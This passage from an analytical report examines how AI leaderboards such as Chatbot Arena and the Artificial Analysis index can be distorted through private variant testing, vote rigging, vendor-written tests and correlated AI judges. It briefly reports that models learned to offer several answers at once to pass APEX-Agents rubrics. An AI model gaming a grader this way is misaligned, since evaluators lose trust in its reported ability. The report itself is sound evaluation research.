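Scores on the exam benchmark MMLU barely changed, so the training did not make the model better at everything. But MMLU is multiple-choice and does not measure whether the model also became better at conversation outside the Arena. Some of the gain may come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

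The paper's main findings rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Meta tested 27 private variants | Estimated from the models' own replies |
| Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data | Estimated from published battle counts |
| Arena data raised a model's win rate by up to 112% | Measured on ArenaHard with an AI judge, not by Arena votes |
| Two identical models received ratings 17 points apart | Measured on the Arena |
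| Testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points | Simulated, with an assumed spread between variants |
| 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the Arena listed only 47 as retired | Measured from published battle counts |
| Retiring models while prompts change can reorder the ranking | Simulated with four invented models |

### The best of several equally good variants

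Suppose a provider tests N variants with the same true rating and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true rating plus a roughly normal error with standard error s. Each error is below x standard errors with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, so all N errors are below that level with probability Φ(x)^N.

Setting that probability to one half gives the median of the largest error. For 10 variants, Φ(x) must equal 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933, so x is 1.50. For 27 variants, Φ(x) must be 0.975 and x is 1.95. The average is slightly higher than the median, because the largest error is occasionally very large. With φ for the normal density:

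expected excess = s × ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

The integral is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In rating points, the published score is too high by the following amounts on average:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Collecting more votes per variant reduces the excess because it reduces the standard error. Votes collected after the provider has chosen a variant reduce it faster, because they did not influence the choice. If the highest-scoring of 27 variants has 3,000 votes and collects another 9,000 after release, its expected excess falls from 12.7 points to about 3.2.

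In practice, variants differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples, and each of 27 variants gets 3,000 votes. The scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, so the best score is about 42 points above the average variant's true rating. On average, about 38 of those points reflect real quality and 4 are luck. Unlimited votes would remove the luck, but the best variant would still be 40 points better than average.

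Singh and colleagues wrongly treat all 42 points as bias, since only about 4 are an error in the published variant's rating. The other 38 are a real advantage over a rival that can test only one variant, as long as the provider releases the variant it tested. However, that variant may only be better at winning Arena votes, as Meta's customised Llama 4 was designed to be.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

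### The operator's reply

Arena published a reply disputing several of the paper's claims, most strongly that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more. That figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive.

The reply is close to correct for equally good variants. The integral above gives a gain of 14 points for 50 variants, while Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 17.7. Their revised simulation gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Most of the 50 points must come from real differences between the variants. Arena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model.

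Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The 17-point gap could easily be chance, but a provider that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it, and here it would have gained four places.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that large labs submit more models because they develop more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs. Those labs may not have known they could test variants privately, or may have had none to test.

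Arena disputed that its policy was unstated, because it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this point.

Arena was right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, with an AI judge instead of human votes, so nobody knows how much the same training would raise a live rating. The dispute over open models' share was mostly about definitions. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%, which includes open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues' two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

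Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable motive, but the practice still gives more data to companies that are already ahead.

### What false votes cost

Honest voters' mistakes partly cancel out, but votes cast to promote one model all bias the ratings in the same direction. If 1% of the votes on an evenly matched model are false wins, its rating rises by about 3.5 points. This is enough to change the order of the leading models when their ratings are close.

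Several simulations have estimated how many votes an attacker would need to change the rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with help from the Arena's developers, estimated that roughly a thousand votes would be enough if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. To move the fifth-placed model to first, an attacker would have needed about 3,100 votes and had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank, even among 1.7 million genuine ones.

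The top rankings can be fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing 0.003% of votes, or three in every 100,000, can change which model ranks first. Two models whose order depends on so few votes are practically tied.

Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate, but not immune. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers manipulation feasible on Arena leaderboards with about 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search. An attacker would need more false votes on the main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. Bettors have a motive as well as developers, since some prediction markets pay out according to the Arena's ranking.

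When the first of these studies appeared, the Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and detection of malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and a further test to tell humans from bots. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it strengthened its filters against repeated prompts and attempts to identify the anonymous models in July 2025. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, but that does not rule out attempts it failed to detect. Singh and colleagues could not check for such attempts because their data was already filtered.

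### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By late October 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, Arena had clearly adopted only one:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Providers see the results of unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model |
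| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers can test several, with no limit except the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. This corrects for unequal sampling in the ratings, but not for the unequal data that companies receive. A provider that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

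Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected "enough fresh votes". The policy covers more models than Arena's original plan, which applied only when a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. But the original plan specified 2,000 fresh votes, and the current policy gives no number.

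The written commitment to open data has weakened. In the mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and the October 2026 version say only that Arena releases "a fraction of the data". Both still claim that anyone can audit the leaderboard, but a fraction of the votes may not be enough to recompute the exact ranking or look for suspicious voting.

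In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Arena found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation to correct both biases. Some of Arena's newer scores for AI agents do not rely on votes, and at least one of these uses an AI judge.

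### Who owns and pays for the Arena

The Arena became a company in April 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, and raised $100 million the next month in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) reports a second round in January 2026, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October 2026, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round that valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

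Arena earns part of its income from companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, so revenue depends on whether they keep ordering evaluations.

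Arena is a conflicted source by the ordinary definition, although it said in its October funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it has begun to fill this role (quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). No public evidence shows that it has changed a rating for a customer, and competing customers would object if it favoured one of them. The conflict is more likely to affect its rules. Many of the developers that can buy its evaluations also benefit from unlimited private testing and the data that comes with it, so Arena has a commercial reason not to restrict either.

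## The Artificial Analysis index: tests made by vendors and graded by AI judges

The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas the Arena relies on visitors' votes. Version 5 of the index came out on 27 October 2026, and the current version is 5.0.1. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, GPT-6 Astra second with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55.

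Artificial Analysis runs every test itself. According to the notes to *Artificial Analysis*, a podcast interview with the company's founders, it does so because AI labs prompt their models differently and report inflated numbers. Google, for instance, used prompts with 32 worked examples when it reported that Gemini 1.0 Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on the exam benchmark MMLU. Artificial Analysis also tests through accounts that don't reveal its name, so that a lab cannot serve it a better model than ordinary customers get. Testing this way removes the selective reporting that the Epoch index cannot avoid, but whoever wrote the tests still has influence, and Artificial Analysis wrote only two of the nine.

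### The makers of the nine tests

The index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes names the maker and grader of each test:

| Test | Task | Maker | Weight | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several weeks | Artificial Analysis | 15% | Judges from three companies |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | Zapier | 5% | Software checks |
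| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | Surge AI | 5% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Cognition | 15% | Software tests and GPT-6 Luna |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks in a command line | Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and volunteers | 10% | Software tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a command line | Stanford researchers with the Terminal-Bench team | 15% | Software tests |
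| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | CritPt's authors | 10% | CritPt's grading server |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | Artificial Analysis | 15% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| HLE-Diamond | A cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam | CAIS and Scale AI | 10% | GPT-5.6 Luna |

Vendors made or helped to make tests that account for 65% of the index. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, so Cognition is measuring its rivals' models. Surge AI and Scale AI sell training data to AI developers. Zapier sells businesses software that connects their apps and automates routine work.

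These interests could push scores in different directions. A data vendor benefits from a test that models fail, because low scores suggest that developers need more data. The best model passes only 33% of attempts on GDP.pdf. A vendor that sells developers practice tasks in the same style as its test could also cause soft contamination without leaking any questions. There is no evidence that this has happened with GDP.pdf, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

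In its methodology, Artificial Analysis names the maker of each test and explains how it ran the test. It also lists the differences between its version of GDP.pdf and Surge AI's, which uses a different judge and sends the model the original file instead of extracted text. But it does not say in these entries which AI developers buy from the makers, or whether money passes between the makers and Artificial Analysis.

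One vendor's test can substantially affect the top of the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and GPT-6 Astra scored 42%. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so this 4-point lead accounts for 0.6 points of the published 1-point gap between the two models on the index. Removing FrontierCode and scaling up the other weights would reduce the gap to about half a point, and could even change the order, because the published scores are rounded.

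The two Terminal-Bench tests together carry 25% of the weight. They share Stanford developers, a grading method and the program through which models use the command line, so a problem with any of these could affect both. But the two tests can give very different results. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scored only 34% on the science version, where GPT-6 Astra led with 63%.

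AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt, which make up 40% of the index, are similarly linked because all three use Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own program for running agents. Using the same program for all models makes the comparison fairer than letting each developer choose its own. But a model that works badly with Stirrup will lose points on all three tests, and this will look like three separate weaknesses.

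### Private tests

Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index. According to Artificial Analysis, they made up 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. The private tests are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience.

Keeping a test private prevents the kind of leak that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it does not fully protect the test. Whenever Artificial Analysis tests a closed model, it sends the questions, but not the answers, to the developer's servers. Outsiders also cannot check a private answer key, which can contain many errors, as FrontierMath's did.

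For version 5, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or wrong questions in AA-Omniscience and removed questions that had become too easy. Removing easy questions raises the share of any faulty ones left in the test. CritPt has 70 problems, and the index uses the 40 left after removing those that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. Models rarely solve a problem with a wrong answer key, so nearly all such problems would remain. If 3 of the 70 were faulty and all 3 remained, the error rate would rise from 4% to 7.5%.

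### What Artificial Analysis sells

Some of the companies that Artificial Analysis ranks are also its customers. It sells businesses data and advice on choosing AI, and offers AI labs "private benchmarking and launch support". It calls itself "the independent benchmarking company for AI". Under its stated independence policy, providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing.

The policy rules out the crudest abuses but leaves open how many labs buy private benchmarking, how much they pay and which tests they can use. If a lab can run several unreleased versions of a model through the index's private tests, it can release the one that scores best, as developers do on Chatbot Arena.

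### Grading by AI

AI judges help grade tests worth 60% of the index. The methodology's summary table mentions them for tests worth only 30%, but the detailed entries show that AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience use them too. OpenAI's Luna models are the only AI judges on four tests, together worth 45% of the index.

How much a judge can distort the result depends on its task. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, the judge only decides whether an answer matches the answer key. On GDP.pdf and FrontierCode, it checks work against written criteria. AA-Briefcase leaves the most room for taste, because its judges also decide which of two reports has the better analysis and which looks more professional.

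A judge's small mistakes can add up even with written criteria. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria, independently, a flawless model would score about 88%. Such errors lower every model's score by a similar proportion, so they affect the scores more than the ranking.

A bias towards particular models would be more serious. Suppose bias in Luna's grading raises a model's result by 2 percentage points on each of the four tests Luna grades. The model's index score would then rise by 0.9 points, nearly the whole gap between first and second place. If four unrelated judges each graded one of those tests, and each was typically off by 2 points in either direction, the index score would typically be off by 0.5 points.

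The launch results do not suggest that Luna strongly favours OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the four tests that Luna grades, while GPT-6 Astra came first only on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, for which Artificial Analysis lists no AI judge. Luna could still have a small bias, since Claude might have led by more with another judge. Regrading the same answers with a judge from a different company would test this.

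### A panel that does not vote

AA-Briefcase is the only one of the nine tests with judges from more than one company. For pass-or-fail checks, Artificial Analysis uses Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For comparisons between two submissions, it uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It calls each trio a panel, but a single judge, picked at random, decides each verdict. A given pass-or-fail check always goes to the same judge, so it is equally strict for every model.

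This costs a third as much as asking all three judges, and it limits how much any one judge can affect the total. But it gives up the chance for two judges to outvote the third. The following invented example shows the share of wrong verdicts when a judge errs on 10% of checks:

| Which judges err | One judge picked at random | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the three | 3.3% | 0% |
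| All three, independently | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three, on the same checks | 10% | 10% |

AA-Briefcase combines many verdicts, so independent mistakes partly cancel in the final score even without a vote. Artificial Analysis also allows for unreliable verdicts when it converts the comparisons into ratings. Neither helps when all three judges favour the same kind of mistake.

The grading instructions create one such weakness. On pass-or-fail checks, judges see the submitted report but not the source files it cites, and are instructed to assess citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". A convincing but false citation could therefore get past all three judges. Adding a fourth judge from another company would not help, because it would receive the same instructions and would not see the source files either.

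Which companies supply the judges also matters. Suppose each judge passes its own company's models 3 percentage points more often than it should. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, their own company's judge grades about a third of the checks, so they each gain about 1 point. Models from other developers gain nothing, which puts them at a disadvantage.

The effect on the index would be modest, since AA-Briefcase carries 15% of the weight. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1, so a 100-point change in the rating moves the index by 0.75 points. Artificial Analysis fixes this value when it adds a model. Raschka points out in *aa intelligence index* that the published rating can change later while the model's index total stays the same.

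### How often models make the same mistakes

The value of a panel depends on how often its judges make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 models. It used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

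On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, design.

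Wrong answer keys could explain part of this. The questions come from the MMLU family, which has known errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, which happens most often with accurate models. The 60% is therefore probably somewhat too high as a measure of shared error, though nobody has shown by how much.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Anyone choosing judges by company name would have counted them as independent.

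Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge the others, treating the judge's own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. The judges for HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience have a separate answer key, which should prevent most of this. AA-Briefcase has no such key for its comparisons of analysis.

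Kohli's panel of nine judges allows a more direct check of the effective-number formula. Besides the human-annotated reasoning items, Kohli tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which gives:

effective number = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52 = 1.99

Nine votes thus carried about as much information as two. The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while its best single judge was right on 95.5%. On the reasoning items, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

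Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from the three companies on the AA-Briefcase panel, had pairwise error correlations of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52. By the formula, those three count as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' newer trio, with xAI's Grok in place of Gemini, also counts as 1.4.

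Some of the errors in Kohli's reasoning test are debatable. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, because the panel's effective number was only 2.7 even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli also warns that all the tests used fixed options, and that correlations might differ when judges grade long pieces of work, as they do for AA-Briefcase.

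### Correcting votes for dependence

If some judges tend to repeat each other, a better rule could give their agreement less weight. Suppose two judges are exact copies, a third is independent, and each is right 80% of the time. If the copies vote yes and the third votes no, a rule that treats all three as independent puts the probability of yes at 80%. Counting the copies as a single vote lowers it to 50%.

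Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed such a rule from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and let y be the true answer. Then:

P(votes | y) ∝ exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k)

The first sum covers every judge, and h_j describes how inclined judge j is to vote yes. The second covers every pair of judges, and the coupling W_jk describes how much more often judges j and k vote yes together than they would if they voted independently. Both h_j and W_jk can differ depending on whether the true answer is yes or no. The rule calculates the probability of the observed votes in each case, weights it by how common that answer is, and picks the more likely answer. If all couplings are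 zero, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted vote.

The method does not need human labels. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates the inclinations and couplings from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried it with ten judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. Accuracy rose on all three:

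| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

An earlier version of the study suggests that extra judges add little without such a correction. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a simple majority vote of six judges was right 80% of the time on relevance and 69% on toxicity, almost the same as with ten.

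These gains seem to contradict Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme could make up for correlated judges, but most of the methods Kohli tested assume that judges err independently. The one that used the correlations recovered 21% of the lost accuracy on RewardBench and made results worse on another dataset. Balasubramanian and colleagues also leave the best single judge out of their comparison, and on three of Kohli's four datasets the best single judge beat every combined vote. Some of their judges must have been poor at assessing summaries, since about half the summaries were correct and a plain majority vote did little better than guessing. A method that learns which judges to distrust has more to gain when some judges are poor.

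The couplings also show how far judges from the same company resemble one another:

| Task | Anthropic pairs | Meta pairs | DeepSeek pair | Pairs from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Toxicity | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Judges from the same company were usually more strongly coupled than judges from different companies, though DeepSeek's two models were an exception on summaries. The difference was small for relevance and much larger for toxicity. A coupling measures what two judges share after accounting for the other judges' votes, so it is not the same as Kohli's correlation. The two studies suggest that using judges from several companies removes some shared error but leaves the part common to nearly all current models.

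The Ising correction cannot remove that common part if it affects every judge in the same way. If all ten judges prefer longer summaries, a method that uses only their votes may treat longer summaries as truly better. The correction also needs several votes on each item, but AA-Briefcase normally collects one. Artificial Analysis would have to send a sample of submissions to all three judges before it could estimate the couplings.

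### Calibrating judges against people

A common reply to these problems is that an evaluator can measure a judge's errors on items that people have graded and then correct for them. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for every combination of judge and tested model, because a judge can overrate one model and underrate another. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected score = judge's average on all items + (human average − judge's average) on a random sample

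This can remove a bias that all the judges share, which voting among them cannot do. Kohli's discouraging result about weighting judges by accuracy does not apply here, because Kohli tested whether individual verdicts were right, and a ranking only needs each model's average to be right.

The number of human grades limits how precise the result can be. Suppose a model should pass half of its checks, and the judge grades 90% of them correctly, with its mistakes split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails. With 500 human-graded checks and no judge, the margin of error is 4.4 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on a very large number of other checks reduces it to 2.8 points. But if the model should pass 90% of its checks and the judge is still wrong on one in ten, adding its verdicts with this simple correction does not reduce the margin of error.

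Kohli cites a more general proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the strongest models. The pass-or-fail judges for AA-Briefcase are older than the models at the top of the index, although grading against written criteria is easier than doing the work.

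Calibration is therefore good at catching a large bias, such as a judge that overrates its own company's models by 10 points, but separating models with close scores takes many more human-graded checks. In the example with a 2.8-point margin, reliably separating two models that are 1 point apart would take about 7,700 checks for each model. The description of AA-Briefcase does not include a figure for how often its judges agree with human experts, so readers cannot tell whether even a large bias would have been noticed.

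## Data suppliers that were breached, bought or closed

Vendors that write tests for AI models often write the models' training material too. Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake AI and micro1 hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to produce example answers, practice tasks and rubrics (criteria for grading an answer). In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter considers such expert data a large part of why models kept improving after developers had scraped most of the web.

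All five firms also make or co-make benchmarks. Mercor's are called APEX, short for AI Productivity Index, and test professional work such as banking and law. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* catalogue offers developers 2,620 training tasks under the name APEX Agents, which is also the name of one of its benchmarks. It also offers 12,000 tasks modelled on SWE-bench and 10,000 on Terminal-Bench. Mercor sells largely to the companies whose models it ranks. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, makers of foundation models supplied about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026, and its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

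Mercor has measured how training on its tasks affects a model's score on its own benchmark, APEX-Agents. In *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on 874 Mercor tasks, none of which appear in the benchmark. Before training, the model passed 3.8% of the benchmark's 480 tasks, or about 18. After training, its pass rate nearly doubled overall and tripled on corporate law. Foody and colleagues count this as a gain in capability, but they report scores only on APEX-Agents, so the model may only have adapted to Mercor's kind of task.

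Surge AI made the GDP.pdf test in the Artificial Analysis index and also sells training data for similar tasks. Its *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* includes practice questions about filings, invoices and medical records, while GDP.pdf tests models on professional documents. Some customers can train on a full dataset and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". If a customer's chosen metric is a public benchmark, Surge AI earns more from data that resembles the benchmark.

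### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP used a compromised security scanner, Trivy, to get the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that LiteLLM dates these releases to 24 March, while The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March. Mercor was among LiteLLM's users.

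On 30 March another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data and was allegedly selling non-exclusive copies for $1 million. Mercor soon confirmed a breach but did not answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Within days Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going.

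The first class action followed on 1 April, and the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* counts at least seven. Some of the suits also accuse Mercor of training clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. Mercor disputes the allegations.

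Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* summarises them and adds that Meta has now ended its work with the company. Mercor's account is much milder than the others:

| | Mercor | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | No figure in its April statements | Four terabytes (Lapsus$) |
| Experts' data | Sensitive data on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 people affected (first lawsuit) |
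| Customers' data | Limited impact, because many customers use their own platforms | Customers' datasets and details of secret projects (unconfirmed reports) |

The two accounts of the experts' data are compatible, since 40,000 is only 0.8% of five million. The accounts of customers' data are harder to reconcile. Mercor gave each customer's findings to that customer privately, so outsiders cannot tell what "limited" meant for any customer.

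### Whether test questions leaked

It is not publicly known whether the thieves took test questions or rubrics. ajing (2026), a personal blog, lists rubrics in the claimed haul, but nobody has confirmed this. The breakdown attributed to the hackers and court filings lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, which together make up essentially all of the four terabytes. But hundreds of questions and rubrics could fit in a few megabytes, so the breakdown does not rule out that they were taken.

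A leak would have made little difference to APEX-Agents, because Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, had already published all 480 tasks in January, with their rubrics and model answers. APEX-1 is more vulnerable because its 400 cases, 100 for each of four professions, are private (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*). Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* still lists 400 cases, but the count does not show whether Mercor has replaced any.

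Mercor still runs its leaderboards. The top score on APEX-1 rose from 67.0% for GPT-5 in 2025 to 81.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late 2026, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The rise could come from a year of ordinary progress or from training on 100 similar cases, which the same annotators wrote through the same process and Mercor had released for anyone to use (Mercor, 2025).

In September 2026 Mercor replaced APEX-Agents with a revised version of 240 tasks. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some tasks were unclear and that models had learned to offer several answers at once, which raised their scores because the rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present. They do not mention the breach. The revision would be a poor remedy for a leak anyway, because Mercor published the new tasks and answers too. Mercor's *APEX-Agents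 1.1* forbids training on them, but Mercor has no obvious way to check that developers comply.

Other publishers have also kept the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* reports separate results, but the test is not one of the nine in the company's Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* still describes the 480-task version. Anyone who combines scores from these sites could therefore mix two versions of the test under one name.

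An aggregator that uses APEX-1 could ask Mercor whether the private cases were on the affected systems. It could also commission new cases and compare models' scores on the old and new ones. Models released before the breach would show how much the two sets differ in difficulty. Suppose those models score 60% on the old cases and 55% on the new ones, so the new cases are 5 points harder. If a later model scores 80% on the old cases and 65% on the new ones, its gap is 10 points wider than the difference in difficulty explains, which suggests that it was trained on the old cases. This comparison would not detect training on similar Mercor tasks, which would raise both scores.

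### New tasks from a company that sells practice

Mercor also writes additional tasks for ten public benchmarks and reports scores on them beside the public ones. For SWE-bench Verified, it wrote 50:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% |

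The models are 18 points apart on the public tasks but 4 points apart on Mercor's, a gap well within the margin of error for 50 tasks. One explanation is that the Claude models had memorised more of the public tasks. But Mercor also sells 12,000 practice tasks in the same style, and a developer's models might do better on Mercor's 50 test tasks if it had bought them, without being better at programming. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing who bought the practice tasks, which vendors and developers rarely disclose.

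Mercor sells training data, so it also benefits if models do worse on its tasks than on the public ones. It advertises that data on the same page as the leaderboards.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Mercor grew partly because a competitor, Scale AI, changed ownership. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who kept his seat on Scale's board (Fortune, 2025). The deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' AI development through Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were reportedly pulling back.

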